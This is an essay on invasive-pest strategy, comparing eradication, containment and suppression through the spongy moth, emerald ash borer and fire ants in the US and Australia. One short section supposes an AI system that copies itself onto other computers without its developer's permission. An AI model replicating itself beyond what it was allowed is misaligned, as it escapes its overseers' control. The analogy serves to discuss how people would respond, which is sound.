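# Choosing containment over eradication: spongy moth, emerald ash borer, fire ants and self-replicating AI

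## Three responses to a spreading pest

An invasive species is an organism that reaches a region where it did not evolve, usually with human help, and then multiplies and does damage there. Liebhold and Tobin (2008), in *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management*, divide an invasion into arrival, establishment (growth to the point where natural extinction becomes very unlikely) and spread. Most arriving species fail to establish. Once a species has established and begun to spread, a government can try to remove the whole population, try to hold it in place or slow it down, or let it spread and spend its money on reducing the harm. Pest managers have faced this choice for more than a century, and it now arises for AI systems that can copy themselves.

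### A circular patch

A hypothetical pest occupies a circle of land 10 kilometres in radius and advances 5 kilometres a year in every direction. Its range, the area it occupies, starts at about 314 square kilometres. If nobody intervenes, after ten years the radius is 60 kilometres and the range is about 11,300 square kilometres, 36 times its original size.

**Eradication** means removing every individual from a defined area, so that the pest returns only if something introduces it again. In the example, the circle shrinks to nothing. The area must be defined because a moth can be absent from Oregon while it thrives in Michigan. A new population founded after a successful eradication is a reintroduction. Liebhold and Tobin agree with the ecologist Daniel Simberloff that reintroduction only lowers the value of eradication, while some critics hold that it makes eradication pointless. Simberloff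 argued that removing a pest several times can still cost far less than letting it settle.

**Containment** means keeping the pest within a limited range, or slowing its spread beyond that range, without trying to remove it all. If a program stops the spread, the circle's radius stays at 10 kilometres. If it only slows the advance from 5 kilometres a year to 2, the radius after ten years is 30 kilometres and the area is about 2,800 square kilometres, a quarter of what it would be without the program. The pest then reaches a town 50 kilometres beyond the original edge after 25 years instead of 10.

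The official definition of containment is narrower, covering efforts to stop a pest's spread but not to slow it. The glossary that accompanies the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty on plant pests, defines containment as measures in and around an infested area "to prevent spread of a pest", as quoted in the IPPC Secretariat's *Explanatory document on ISPM 5 (Glossary of Phytosanitary Terms)* (2025). Liebhold and Tobin define it as a strategy to reduce the rate of spread. They think slowing may be the most realistic aim, since stopping or reversing a spread probably takes greater resources. Their wider definition fits practice better, since the US program against the spongy moth, Slow the Spread, aims to slow the moth's advance.

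**Living with a pest** means no longer trying to control its range. The circle grows at its natural 5 kilometres a year, and the money goes to reducing damage inside it. A city might inject its best trees with insecticide, or a school might put out ant bait. Governments can also release natural enemies that lower the pest's numbers, which is called biological control. The nearest glossary term is suppression, which covers measures that reduce pest populations in an infested area.

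As a pest spreads, the work of eradication grows faster than the work of containment. Eradication has to reach the whole range, whose area grows with the square of the radius, while containment happens mostly along the edge, which grows in proportion to the radius. When a circular range grows from 10 to 20 kilometres in radius, the area to clear quadruples and the edge to watch doubles.

Biologists can also work out the spread rate from the infested area *A*. They estimate the radius as √(*A*/π) and calculate how much it changes from year to year. Ranges are seldom circular, though, and a coast or a large lake will bias the result. In such cases, Liebhold and Tobin suggest averaging the distance between successive boundaries instead.

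### How insects spread

The smooth growth of the circle corresponds to one real process. Insects breed, their offspring move a short way, and the edge of the continuously occupied range creeps outward. That moving edge is the population front. The ecologist John Skellam described its motion by combining exponential population growth with random movement. In his model the front settles to a constant speed

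*V* = 2√(*rD*),

where *r* is the rate at which the population multiplies under ideal conditions and *D* measures how far individuals wander. Because of the square root, a pest has to breed four times as fast to advance twice as fast.

The formula matches some invasions well but fails for many others, largely because it leaves out long jumps. When a moth's eggs ride on a trailer or a beetle larva travels inside a log, they can start an outlying colony far ahead of the front. The colony grows, meets other colonies and eventually merges with the front, so the range expands much faster than it would through short moves alone. Ecologists call this mixture of short and long moves stratified dispersal. Liebhold and Tobin report that Argentine ant colonies that made long jumps drove a spread about three times as fast as colonies that moved only short distances. The spread can also speed up over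 time, which never happens in Skellam's model.

For many species, people cause most of the jumps ahead of the spreading front, so the jumps follow some pattern. They become rarer with distance from the front. In Germany, jumps by the horse chestnut leafminer, a small moth, were more common where more people lived.

A program that finds and removes an outlying colony eradicates the pest on the scale of the colony and contains it on the scale of the whole range. Liebhold and Tobin consider this the most efficient way to reduce spread in most cases, because treating a few small patches slows the front considerably.

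Small colonies are also fragile. Below a certain density, many species decline without any outside pressure. This is called the Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Allee. Males may fail to find females, or there may be too few insects to overcome a tree's defences. US port inspectors intercepted the European spruce bark beetle 286 times between 1985 and 2001, but it has never become established in North America, probably because it can colonise living trees only in large groups. The Allee effect also means that an eradication program can succeed without killing every insect, by pushing the population below the threshold so that the rest die out. One or two aerial sprayings have eradicated sparse spongy moth colonies, even though the spray kills at most 95% of the insects.

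### Three insects

The spongy moth (*Lymantria dispar*) is native to Europe, North Africa and Asia. Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French artist and amateur entomologist who wanted to rear silk moths, accidentally released it behind his house in Medford, near Boston, in 1868 or 1869. His neighbours complained of caterpillars about twelve years later. *Slow the Spread* (Coleman and Liebhold, 2023) lists more than 300 species of tree and shrub that the moth can eat, with oaks among its favourites. Since the 1920s the moth has stripped leaves from over 39 million hectares in total. A healthy tree often grows a second set of leaves, but several severe years in a row can kill it. Americans called the insect the gypsy moth until 2022, when the Entomological Society of America adopted the new name because the old one can offend.

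Female spongy moths of the strain now widespread in North America cannot fly. Young caterpillars drift on silk threads, usually for between 10 metres and a few hundred metres (Walter and Liebhold, *Recent Developments in Lymantria dispar Spread*, 2023). The front has nonetheless moved between 3 and 29 kilometres a year at various times since 1900. People account for much of the difference by moving vehicles and household furniture, where females often lay masses of a few hundred to a thousand eggs. Storms sometimes contribute by blowing males far ahead of the front. The Asian strain would be harder to contain because its females fly. Inspectors occasionally intercept it at US ports (NAISMA, *Spongy Moth*, 2025).

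The emerald ash borer (*Agrilus planipennis*) is a metallic green beetle from north-eastern China, Korea and eastern Russia. Specialists identified it in July 2002 from specimens that had emerged from ash logs in south-east Michigan, but tree rings show that it had established there by the early 1990s at the latest (Herms and McCullough, 2014, *Emerald Ash Borer Invasion of North America*). The detection lag, the time between a population's founding and its discovery, was therefore about a decade. The beetle probably came in crates or pallets made of infested ash wood. Its larvae feed under the bark and cut the tissue that carries water and nutrients. Once a tree's canopy visibly thins, the tree usually dies within two to four years. Asian ash species generally resist the beetle unless they are already under stress, but most North American species do not, and in some forests near Detroit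 more than 99% of the ash trees have died. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) lists infestations in 37 states and the District of Columbia (*Emerald Ash Borer*).

Sources disagree about how far the borer flies. Herms and McCullough cite tethered females that averaged 1.7 kilometres in a day, with a possible lifetime total of 9.8 kilometres. APHIS's *Removal of Emerald Ash Borer Domestic Quarantine Regulations* (2020) gives up to 12.5 miles (20 kilometres) a day and states that some females may fly more than 100 miles in their lifetime. Field evidence suggests that most beetles fly much shorter distances. When researchers felled and peeled trees around two known starting points, at least 70% of the larval tunnels lay within 100 metres, and the farthest was 750 metres away. Such searches can easily miss a rare long flight, so they are better evidence of the typical distance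 than of the maximum. People have also carried the borer well beyond its flight range in firewood, logs and nursery trees.

The red imported fire ant (*Solenopsis invicta*) came from South America to the port of Mobile, Alabama, most likely in the 1930s and probably in soil used as ballast in cargo ships, according to APHIS's *Imported Fire Ants*. A genetic study by DeWayne Shoemaker and Kenneth Ross, reported in PCT's *Nine to Twenty Individual Fire Ant Queens Started U.S. Fire Ant Population*, traced the US population to between nine and 20 queens. The ant harms crops and wildlife, but Williams, in *Imported Ants in the Southeast*, ranks its sting as the most serious problem because it can kill a hypersensitive person. Imported fire ants, which include a related black species and hybrids of the two, now infest more than 367 million acres (about 149 million hectares) by APHIS's count, roughly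 twice the area of Texas.

Unlike the other two insects, the fire ant has several good ways of spreading without human help. Winged queens and males leave the nest on mating flights, and whole colonies float down rivers after a flood. People carry the ants longer distances. According to the University of Tennessee, newly mated queens land on cars, trucks and trains, and entire nests move with shipments of hay, soil or nursery stock. Between 1930 and 1975 the ant's range grew by about 21 kilometres a year.

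### Quarantine and the value of delay

A pest quarantine is mainly a rule about goods. Nobody may ship certain articles out of a listed area unless the articles meet set conditions. The fire ant quarantine, for example, covers nursery stock, hay and soil-moving equipment. Quarantines are a containment measure aimed at long-distance spread through shipped goods, and they can't stop a beetle from flying across the county line. APHIS noted that the federal quarantine for the ash borer also covered only commercial shipments between states, so it didn't apply to a family taking firewood to a campsite or a sawmill moving logs within one state.

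Quarantining a pest or slowing its spread often postpones the damage rather than preventing it for good, so a planner needs a way to value the delay. Economists use a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits, partly because money not spent today can earn a return. The marked-down amount is called the present value. At a discount rate *d*, a cost *C* due in *t* years has a present value of *C*/(1 + *d*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

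Suppose the pest will cost the town 50 kilometres from the edge of the circle $1 million, once, when it arrives. At a discount rate of 4%, that cost has a present value of about $676,000 if the pest arrives in 10 years, and about $375,000 if slowing the spread delays it to year 25. The delay is worth about $300,000 to the town today, even though the town eventually pays the full $1 million. At a discount rate of zero, delaying this single cost would be worth nothing. If the pest did damage every year after it arrived, the town would also avoid 15 years of that damage, which would be a gain at any discount rate.

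### The same choice for replicating AI

A replicating AI is an AI system that can set up running copies of itself on other computers without its developer's permission. If one got loose, governments and companies would have to choose between hunting down every copy, restricting which machines copies could reach, and accepting the copies while protecting whatever they might harm. The AI's range is the computers on which copies run or could run, and its spread rate is how fast the number of copies grows. Parts of the comparison with insects fit poorly. Copies move over networks, so physical distance does little to separate a front from its outlying colonies. A program also needs no mate, so a lone surviving copy might rebuild the population, whereas a lone moth would die without offspring. Some insects also reproduce without mating, such as the hemlock woolly adelgid, a sap-sucking pest of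 North American forests. Liebhold and Tobin point out that a shortage of mates cannot hold it back.

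## The case for eradication: fire ants in Australia

Eradication is the only one of the three responses whose cost can end. A government that contains a pest has to pay for surveys and treatment for as long as it wants the pest contained, and one that lives with a pest keeps paying for the damage. After a successful eradication, most of the spending ends once a few more years of checking are complete. Supporters can therefore defend a budget far larger than the damage the pest is doing today by comparing it with all the damage the pest would do later. Australia has acted on this argument since 2001, when it began its campaign against the red imported fire ant. The *National Red Imported Fire Ant Eradication Program Strategic Review* (Scott-Orr, Gruber and Zacharin, 2021) describes the campaign as the largest ant eradication ever attempted.

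The case is strongest for small, isolated populations, which a team can surround and treat repeatedly at modest cost. The three reviewers counted eight times that fire ants got through Australian ports and airports between 2001 and 2018. Australian teams eradicated them every time, although proving it took three to eleven years. In *Red Imported Fire Ant in Australia*, Wylie (2016) ranks the eradication at the Port of Brisbane, which covered 8,300 hectares, as the largest of any ant worldwide, and the one at Yarwun in central Queensland as the third largest. Yarwun covered only 71 hectares, so most successful ant eradications have been very small.

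Reintroduction is a greater worry where the pest has a permanent base nearby. In 1989 the entomologist Donald Dahlsten objected that pests established elsewhere on a continent will recolonise the places a program clears. Alexei Sharov and Andrew Liebhold, like Simberloff, replied that removal is still worthwhile when the colonies are isolated. If removing a colony costs $1 million and a new one appears every ten years, the cost averages $100,000 a year. That is a good bargain if an unmanaged colony would do more damage than that each year, but not if colonies arrive so often that removing them becomes a permanent program.

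Dahlsten's objection is weaker in Australia than in North America, because the continent has no other long-established population that could reinfest Brisbane. Ants still arrive by sea, with eight incursions in 18 years, but Australia's record suggests that it can remove new populations at that rate if it finds them early. The population it has failed to remove was already large when anyone noticed it.

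### From near success to a larger range

In 2001 Australian authorities found two separate fire ant populations in Brisbane, one at the port and the other in the western suburb of Richlands. The National Fire Ant Eradication Program (2023) traces both to the United States. The ants had probably been in the area since about 1992 and by 2001 occupied between 28,000 and 71,000 hectares. Teams spread bait made of corn grit and soybean oil with an insect growth regulator, a chemical that interrupts the ants' breeding. Scientific reviewers reported remarkable progress after one year and recommended funding the work until 2004. By 2003 so few ants remained that governments expected eradication to succeed. They cut the budget severely, and the ants rebounded within a few years.

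Jonathan Keith and Daniel Spring reconstructed this period in a 2013 paper in *PNAS*. *Delimiting a species’ geographic range using posterior sampling and computational geometry* (Keith, Spring and Kompas, 2019) summarises the method. Their model generates complete histories of the invasion, in which every nest, whether or not anyone found it, has a location, a founding date and a parent nest. The method is Bayesian. It starts from assumptions about how ants breed and spread, then gives more weight to histories that better fit the evidence, which includes the nests people found, the places they searched, the chance that a search would miss a nest, and a map of suitable habitat. Keith and Spring typically drew 10,000 histories and looked at what they had in common.

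Based on a reconstruction of the infestation, the program is estimated to have come close to eradication by 2004. The population then recovered, largely because ants were living outside the area where the program was working. In June 2007 searchers found colonies outside that area at Amberley, south-west of Brisbane. According to the reconstruction, an infestation was already growing around Amberley in 2004 and 2005, although nobody detected a nest there in those years. Other patches in the east also went undetected.

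Scott-Orr and colleagues blame the rebound on the budget cuts, whereas Keith and colleagues give more weight to the undetected nests. Both can be right, since a smaller budget pays for fewer searches. If money was the whole problem, governments could have eradicated the ants by continuing what they were doing in 2003, but more bait in the same places would not have treated Amberley if the reconstruction is right.

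By 2010 the area under movement restrictions had reached 93,000 hectares. A new scientific panel judged the existing methods inadequate for eradication and advised the program to focus on containment for 18 to 24 months while researchers tested something better. The main hope was remote sensing, in which a helicopter carries cameras over open ground in the cooler months, when the ants build visible mounds. In a 2020 trial a later version found about half the nests in its search area, compared with roughly 80% for people on foot. But a helicopter can cover much more land. If it searches all of a 2,500-hectare zone and a ground team searches only 250 hectares of it, the helicopter has a 50% chance of finding a given nest in the zone and the ground team has an 8% chance.

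The program used an early version of the model to search around the estimated edge of the infestation, and Keith and colleagues then checked whether the program had found that edge. For each simulated history, they drew an outline around all the nests alive in April 2015. Their most cautious boundary included every location that fell inside more than one in a thousand of those outlines. Most of this boundary matched the outer limit of the area already under aerial surveillance, so they concluded that the program knew where the ants were, apart from a few places where the surveillance area needed modest extensions.

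Independent reviewers in 2016 calculated that eradication would return $25 in benefits for every dollar spent. They warned of a "small window of opportunity" and said the budget of A$19 million a year was too low. Governments did not approve a larger plan until July 2017. By then the remote-sensing unit had been out of service for two years, and its successor was not fully in use until 2021. In the winter of 2017 searchers inspected only about 200 hectares beyond the 2015 boundary and found two infestations 10 to 11 kilometres from the nearest known nests. The boundary may have been accurate when Keith and colleagues drew it, but the program had planned and budgeted a ten-year campaign around it.

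Governments had spent A$366.9 million by 2017, and then committed another A$411.4 million for the decade to 2027. The plan was to clear farmland in the west first and work eastwards, leaving most of built-up Brisbane until later. The recommended treatment was six rounds of bait, usually over two years. In each of the first two years, most of the western zone received only one to four rounds because of bad weather, difficult terrain and a shortage of helicopters. Some land received none, often because it was an organic farm or had free-range poultry. Nearly all later detections in treated areas were within 2 kilometres of a gap in earlier treatment. The operational area grew from about 500,000 hectares in 2017–18 to 748,000 in 2020–21.

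The bait worked where crews applied it properly. In the first zone they treated, the number of sites with reported fire ants fell from 176 in 2017 to 47 in 2020, while in the largely unmanaged area around Brisbane it rose from 3,519 to 9,674. Reports are a rough measure because they depend on how many people live nearby and whether they recognise the ants. However, the program had concentrated its publicity in the zones it was trying to clear, which should have increased reports there.

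### Three options and their costs

In 2021 Scott-Orr and colleagues concluded that the program was slowing the ants' spread but could neither eradicate nor contain them within its budget. They proposed three alternatives.

| Option | National program, per year | Queensland government and others, per year | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicate by 2032 | A$200–300 million | A$100–250 million | No fire ants in south-east Queensland |
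| Contain and suppress | A$150–250 million | A$150–350 million or more | Ants confined to south-east Queensland |
| Wind down | None | Damage of up to A$2 billion | Uncontrolled national spread |

Under the first option, crews would spread bait three times a year in a ring from 2 kilometres inside the edge of the infestation to at least 10 kilometres outside it. They would keep treating farmland, while councils, businesses and state agencies took over treatment in the towns. From 2028 the program would search for surviving ants and shrink the treated area as it found none. The second option would keep the outer ring but cut treatment inside it, and would continue "in perpetuity". Under the third, each state would manage its own ants. The reviewers expected the ants to reach major cities within a few years and go unnoticed there for another five to ten years, by which time eradication would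 be impossible.

They recommended eradication, and their figures make a strong case for it. The two columns of costs add up to A$300–550 million a year for eradication and A$300–600 million or more for containment. Containment saves little because the program has to treat and search the outer ring either way, and it still has to suppress the ants left inside.

The case for eradication is weaker if only the national program's costs are counted. At the midpoints, eradication costs A$250 million a year and containment A$200 million. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 4%, the extra A$50 million a year has a present value of about A$406 million. Success would then save A$200 million a year indefinitely, worth about A$3.4 billion today. On those assumptions, attempting eradication is better than containment if the chance of success is above about 12%.

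The assumptions are generous, though. The reviewers estimated detailed costs only for the first phase, to 2028, and warned that their totals were neither minimums nor maximums. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt would leave the ants no more widespread than containment would. The reviewers thought eradication was still biologically feasible, but called its technical feasibility "unclear at this time" because of the size of the infestation and doubts about remote sensing.

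The case for eradication over winding down depends on a forecast of nearly A$2 billion in damage a year. Electrical and telecommunications equipment accounts for A$508 million of this, because the ants nest in switch boxes and short them out. Cattle losses add more than A$300 million, tourism more than A$200 million and medical care A$178 million. Some of the arithmetic is crude. The wheat figure of A$200 million, for example, is 10% of the crop's value, but the underlying estimate was a 10% cut in farmers' gross margins, which are smaller.

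The Australia Institute, a think tank, estimates that if the ants spread across the country they would sting 8.3 million people a year and kill 33, as reported in Xinhua's *Invasive fire ants detected at western Sydney freight facility* (2026). Scott-Orr and colleagues had already published the same 8.3 million figure. They took the finding that 30% to 89% of people in infested areas are stung each year and applied the low end to the whole population. The matching totals are therefore probably the same estimate. It applies to a fully infested Australia, and the ants would take decades to spread that far even if nobody tried to stop them.

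Serious damage usually begins five to ten years after fire ants reach an area, and that delay affects every cost-benefit study of the program. On one 70-hectare property at Purga, west of Brisbane, surveyors found no fire ants in 2005 and an estimated 32,000 mounds in 2010. The Australia Institute has argued that a 15-year horizon leaves out most of the benefit of eradication. If eradication takes ten years and then saves a fixed sum every year, a study that stops at year 15 counts all of the cost but only five years of savings. Those five years account for 18% of the savings' present value at a 4% discount rate, and 29% at 7%. A longer horizon is therefore fairer to eradication, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that the country stays free of the ants or removes new arrivals cheaply.

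### Has the program slowed the ants tenfold?

Scott-Orr and colleagues estimate that the ants have spread through south-east Queensland at an average of 4.9 kilometres a year, with local rates from zero to 11.9. They compare this with 48 kilometres a year in the United States and 80 in China. The National Fire Ant Eradication Program's *Potential spread of fire ants* uses the same comparison to estimate that without the program the ants could by now have reached Longreach, Bowen and Canberra. At 48 kilometres a year, the ants would spread 960 kilometres in twenty years, about the distance from Brisbane to Canberra.

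The American figure comes from Texas between 1957 and 1967 and is more than twice the national average of 21 kilometres a year for 1930 to 1975. Using the national average instead would reduce the apparent effect of the Australian program from a factor of ten to a factor of four. Texas was also not an untreated comparison, because the United States did not give up on eradication until 1978.

The ants' early spread in Brisbane suggests an even slower rate without treatment. If they arrived in 1992 and occupied between 28,000 and 71,000 hectares by 2001, the radius of a circle of that area would have grown by only 1 to 1.7 kilometres a year, before anyone treated a nest. Young invasions often speed up, so the ants would probably have spread faster later, but this rate is still far below 48 kilometres a year. For 2015 to 2017, when the reviewers thought the program was doing too little to contain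 the ants, they estimate a spread of 4.8 kilometres a year, almost exactly the rate they later credit to a much larger effort.

The distance queens fly may explain why the two rates are so close. About 90% of them fly less than 500 metres and 99% no more than 2 kilometres, but some reach 5 kilometres and a few go further on the wind. A front that advances about 5 kilometres a year is therefore moving about as fast as the longest ordinary flights would allow. The much faster American and Chinese rates include spread by ants that travelled with soil, hay and plants.

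If the program has made a large difference, it has probably done so by preventing those longer journeys and destroying the colonies they start. Most of the infestations found outside the boundary after 2017 were within 5 kilometres of it, and only two showed evidence of transport in hay. This is consistent with the program having limited human transport. Its movement rules cannot be the whole explanation, however, because inspectors found violations at 34 to 46% of the nurseries they checked and 27 to 41% of the hay producers. Some long jumps may also have gone unnoticed, because the program searched little land beyond its boundary in those years and its scientists estimate that people report fewer than 5% of nests. The fall in ants on treated land is better evidence that the program works than the comparison with Texas, though it cannot show how far the ants would have spread without the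 program.

### The current plan and the Sydney colonies

In July 2023, agriculture ministers approved a new plan for 2023 to 2027, following the reviewers' recommendation to pursue eradication by 2032. The federal government says it is contributing more than A$296 million, according to The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026). The federal government paid 52% of the previous plan. If its share is similar now, the total is a little under A$600 million, or about A$145 million a year. That is less than the A$200–300 million the reviewers thought the national program would need for eradication, and slightly below their lowest figure for containment.

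The early results are mixed. In its *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (March 2026), the consultancy GHD rated its confidence in the program's delivery "Amber", meaning it saw significant problems that looked solvable if managers dealt with them promptly. Surveillance and compliance work was increasing, but treatment lagged behind its targets. The program also appeared to have spent less than its budget, so a shortage of money does not fully explain the missing treatment. Delays in the first year had already led officials to draw up a second document in May 2024 to adjust the plan.

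GHD wrote that successful delivery still appeared feasible. It was judging the program's management and direction, because its terms of reference excluded the technical feasibility, costs and benefits of eradication, and any alternatives. The Amber rating is therefore weak evidence on whether Australia should be trying to eradicate the ants.

The plan's funding ends in June 2027. GHD found no business case for the years after that and warned that the uncertainty was already making it harder to hire staff and buy supplies. The program has slowed twice before, after the budget cuts of 2003 and between 2015 and 2018, and both times the infestation had grown by the time work picked up again.

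The eradication program has also had to deal with new arrivals. In October 2026 the New South Wales government announced that federal officers had found a nest at a freight facility in Enfield, 11 kilometres west of central Sydney. Genetic tests indicated that the ants had probably come from overseas in a container, not from Queensland, and detection dogs found no other nests nearby. In late November a member of the public reported another nest in an industrial area at Auburn, 17 kilometres west of the centre. Experts thought it could be about 12 months old, according to Xinhua's *Second imported fire ant nest detected in Sydney* (2026). If so, it was found much sooner than the ants in Brisbane, which went undetected for nine years.

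Investigators destroyed the Auburn nest, then found a wider infestation that included a colony with several queens, the first of its kind in the state. They believe these ants came from a different source than the Enfield ants, probably also overseas. By November 25 the state had set up a taskforce to find and destroy any more nests, The Queenslander reported.

Colonies with several queens are harder to kill than single-queen colonies and can be denser, with up to 5,000 mounds per hectare against about 500. They spread more slowly on their own because their queens seldom fly, and Scott-Orr and colleagues estimate that they advance no more than 30 metres a year on foot. A year-old infestation that spread only this way should still be small enough for a team to surround. The greater danger is that trucks carried ants away from the Auburn site in soil, plants or building materials before anyone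 recognised them.

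## The case for slowing the spread: spongy moth

Australia is still trying to eradicate its fire ants. The spongy moth population of the eastern United States is far too large to remove, and the aim there is only to slow its spread. The government chose this aim after eradication and two fixed barriers had failed.

In the 1890s crews in Massachusetts poured boiling water and creosote on egg masses, burned infested trees and sprayed arsenic compounds. They also wrapped tree trunks in burlap and each day killed the caterpillars that hid underneath, but the moth kept spreading. In 1923 federal and state agencies set up a barrier zone from Canada to Long Island, along the Champlain and Hudson valleys, in which crews looked for new colonies and treated them. By 1939 the moth had infested the zone, and the money ran out in 1941 when the United States entered the Second World War. A second barrier,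 from the Adirondacks to the Allegheny Plateau, lasted from 1953 to 1958 and relied on the insecticide DDT, but the moth overran it too.

Coleman and Liebhold nevertheless credit the 1923 barrier with slowing the moth, and the historical spread rates partly support them. Liebhold and two colleagues calculated in 1992 that the moth spread 9.45 kilometres a year from 1900 to 1915, 2.82 from 1916 to 1965, and 20.78 after that. But the slow period began seven years before the barrier and continued for 24 years after the barrier ended, so the barrier can't be the whole explanation. Decades of spraying with lead arsenate and then DDT may also explain part of the slowdown.

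A fixed line is hard to hold because people carry egg masses across it, and crews have to find every colony that starts beyond it. If the zone moves with the moth, some forest is lost when crews miss a colony, but the program doesn't fail. Agencies still eradicate isolated populations far from the front, and have done so in 26 states since 1967. They also suppress outbreaks inside the infested area and enforce a quarantine around it.

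### How the program works

Slow the Spread grew out of trials in Maryland and the Appalachians and became a national program in 2000. It runs on a yearly cycle and aims to cut the moth's rate of spread by at least 60%, from 19.6 kilometres a year to less than 7.8.

From March onwards, seasonal workers, many of them teachers, students and retirees, hang traps in a grid along the front. Each trap contains a synthetic copy of the scent females use to attract males. In the 70 kilometres nearest the infested area, the traps are 5 or 8 kilometres apart and mainly measure the spread. The next 100 kilometres are the action area, where crews look for new colonies to treat. The traps there are 2 kilometres apart in the nearer half and 3 in the farther half. The program monitored about 68,000 traps a year between 2000 and 2020.

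Analysts use the catches to estimate how many males a trap would collect at any point on the map. The 10-moth line joins the places where the estimate is ten, and the action area begins about 10 kilometres beyond it. Tobin (2008), in *Cost Analysis and Biological Ramifications for Implementing the Gypsy Moth Slow the Spread Program*, explains how analysts calculate the spread rate from the same map. They draw lines for catches of 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 moths, measure how far each has moved since the previous year, and average the distances. The rate is negative if the moth has retreated.

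A computer program called the decision algorithm then searches the action area for places where traps catch more moths than those around them. It flags about 730 possible colonies a year and recommends an action for each. The most common recommendation is to do nothing. Another is to set denser traps, 250 metres to 1 kilometre apart, to find the colony's edges. The algorithm recommends treatment for 13% of colonies, and gives priority to dense ones far from the infested area because they would speed up the front the most. Colonies recommended for treatment were on average 45 kilometres from the infested area, with 92 moths in their fullest trap. Those it recommended leaving alone averaged 18 kilometres and 28 moths. Managers can overrule the algorithm, and in Wisconsin they often treat sparser colonies because small colonies there are more likely to survive.

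The usual treatment is mating disruption. In June or July, shortly before the males fly, aircraft scatter synthetic female scent over the forest so that males can't follow the scent of real females. This exploits the Allee effect, because a colony dies out if most of its females go unmated. For denser colonies, crews spray *Bacillus thuringiensis* var. *kurstaki* (Btk), a soil bacterium that kills caterpillars when they eat it, usually twice in spring. Current guidance is to use Btk or another caterpillar-killing product where traps catch more than 60 moths each or where searchers find egg masses or pupae. Btk can also kill other species of caterpillar. By Tobin's figures, a double application of Btk cost $44 an acre between 2000 and 2006, compared with $8.34 for the cheaper dose of mating disruption.

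Crews trap again after treatment to see whether it worked. By the program's own measure, which compares catches before and after, 91% of mating disruption treatments and 81% of treatments with Btk and similar products were at least partly successful. Each autumn, managers redraw the zone around the new 10-moth line and plan the next year's work. The zone has moved west through Wisconsin since 2000, but in the central states, mainly Ohio, its inner edge has moved back about 90 kilometres into land the moth had already occupied.

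The program treated 3,174 colonies between 2000 and 2020, or about 151 a year. Each treatment is meant to eradicate one colony. In a typical year the treatments covered only 0.8% of the action area.

### Why removing colonies slows the front

Sharov and Liebhold's *Model of slowing the spread of gypsy moth* (1998) calculates how much difference this should make. Its two main inputs are the rate at which new colonies start at each distance ahead of the front, *b*(*x*), and the number of moths in a colony of a given age, *n*(*a*).

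These two functions determine the speed of the front, *V*. A place that the front reaches today was a distance *Va* ahead of it *a* years ago. Colonies started there at the rate *b*(*Va*), and each now holds *n*(*a*) moths. Adding up colonies of all ages gives the density of moths at the front:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *b*(*Va*) *n*(*a*) d*a* = *N*,

where *N* is the density that marks the front. The spread rate is the value of *V* that makes the two sides equal.

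Sharov and Liebhold represented the program by setting *b* to zero beyond a certain distance from the front, as if crews removed every colony farther out. This removes from the sum the colonies that would have been oldest and largest when the front arrived. The remaining colonies all started close to the front, so the front has to advance more slowly for them to reach the required density by the time it arrives.

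Suppose a colony takes five years to become dense enough to count as part of the front. If colonies start up to 100 kilometres ahead of the front, it can advance by as much as 20 kilometres a year. If crews remove every colony more than 40 kilometres ahead, the front can advance by no more than 8 kilometres a year, even if they leave the infested area untouched.

With realistic inputs, the model predicted that the program would reduce the spread rate by 54%. In the Appalachians, the rate had fallen by 59% since 1990, when crews began removing isolated colonies. The match is encouraging but is a weak test of the model, because Sharov and Liebhold took their inputs from trap data collected in the same projects and had only one before-and-after comparison. Spread rates also vary so much from year to year that the difference between 54% and 59% means little.

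### Twenty years of results

Coleman, who manages the program, and his colleagues report that the front advanced by an average of 2.6 kilometres a year from 2000 to 2020, 87% below the historical rate of 19.6. The U.S. Forest Service's *Slowing the spread* (2023) gives a slightly smaller reduction, 83%. The yearly figures were erratic. The front retreated by almost 10 kilometres in 2004 and advanced by 18 in 2008, and the program missed its goal in five of the years studied. The standard error of the 2.6 average is 1.8 kilometres, so the true long-run rate could easily be twice as high, which would still meet the goal.

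The 87% also depends on using 19.6 kilometres a year as the historical rate, which is an average of estimates for a moth spreading without a barrier program. For half of the twentieth century the moth spread at 2.82 kilometres a year, almost exactly its rate under Slow the Spread. The faster rate is still the better comparison because it is closer to the moth's rate shortly before the program began. But the moth's history shows that its speed can change several-fold over a few decades, and nobody has fully explained why.

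The average also hides large differences between regions, as Coleman and Liebhold's figures for 2000 to 2020 show.

| Region | Average spread, km a year | Average area treated, hectares a year | Conditions that affect the moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern (mainly Wisconsin and Minnesota) | 9.6 | 88,000 | Small colonies survive well; snow may protect eggs from cold |
| Central (Illinois, Indiana, Ohio) | −2.3 | 46,000 | Much farmland, with scattered woods |
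| Southern (Virginia to Tennessee) | 1.6 | 45,000 | Summer heat near the coast; oak forest in the mountains |

The northern region received the most treatment and still had the fastest spread, above the program's goal. Managers send more aircraft to places where the moth is doing well, so this doesn't show that treatment is useless there. But the regional differences make a single historical rate a poor guide to how fast the moth would have spread in each region without the program. Coleman and colleagues map the range the moth would now occupy if it had advanced 19.6 kilometres a year everywhere since 2000. That range includes all of Ohio, Indiana and North Carolina. The map probably exaggerates the program's effect in farmland and on the hot coastal plain.

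### What else could have slowed the moth

The most awkward alternative explanation is a fungus. *Entomophaga maimaiga* kills spongy moth caterpillars in Japan, and somebody probably brought it to the United States by accident. Scientists first noticed it killing caterpillars in Connecticut in 1989, and it spread quickly through the moth's range. Crews began removing isolated colonies in the Appalachians at almost the same time, so a simple comparison of the moth's spread before and after 1990 can't separate the effect of the fungus from the effect of the removals.

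The fungus could slow the front in two ways. It can spread even where caterpillars are sparse, so it might kill them in small new colonies. It also helps to end outbreaks, which push the front forward. In Virginia and West Virginia the front surged a year after outbreaks up to 100 kilometres behind it, probably because people had carried egg masses out of the infested forest. Walter and Liebhold, in their chapter of the Coleman and Liebhold volume, report that the fungus is present near the front but that nobody knows how much it affects the spread.

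The fungus does best in cool, wet springs, yet the moth has advanced fastest in the cool north, so the fungus alone is not enough to stop it. The program may also make the fungus more effective. Slowing the front narrows the band between dense and sparse populations, and Tobin suggests that spores from the dense populations may then reach newer ones more easily.

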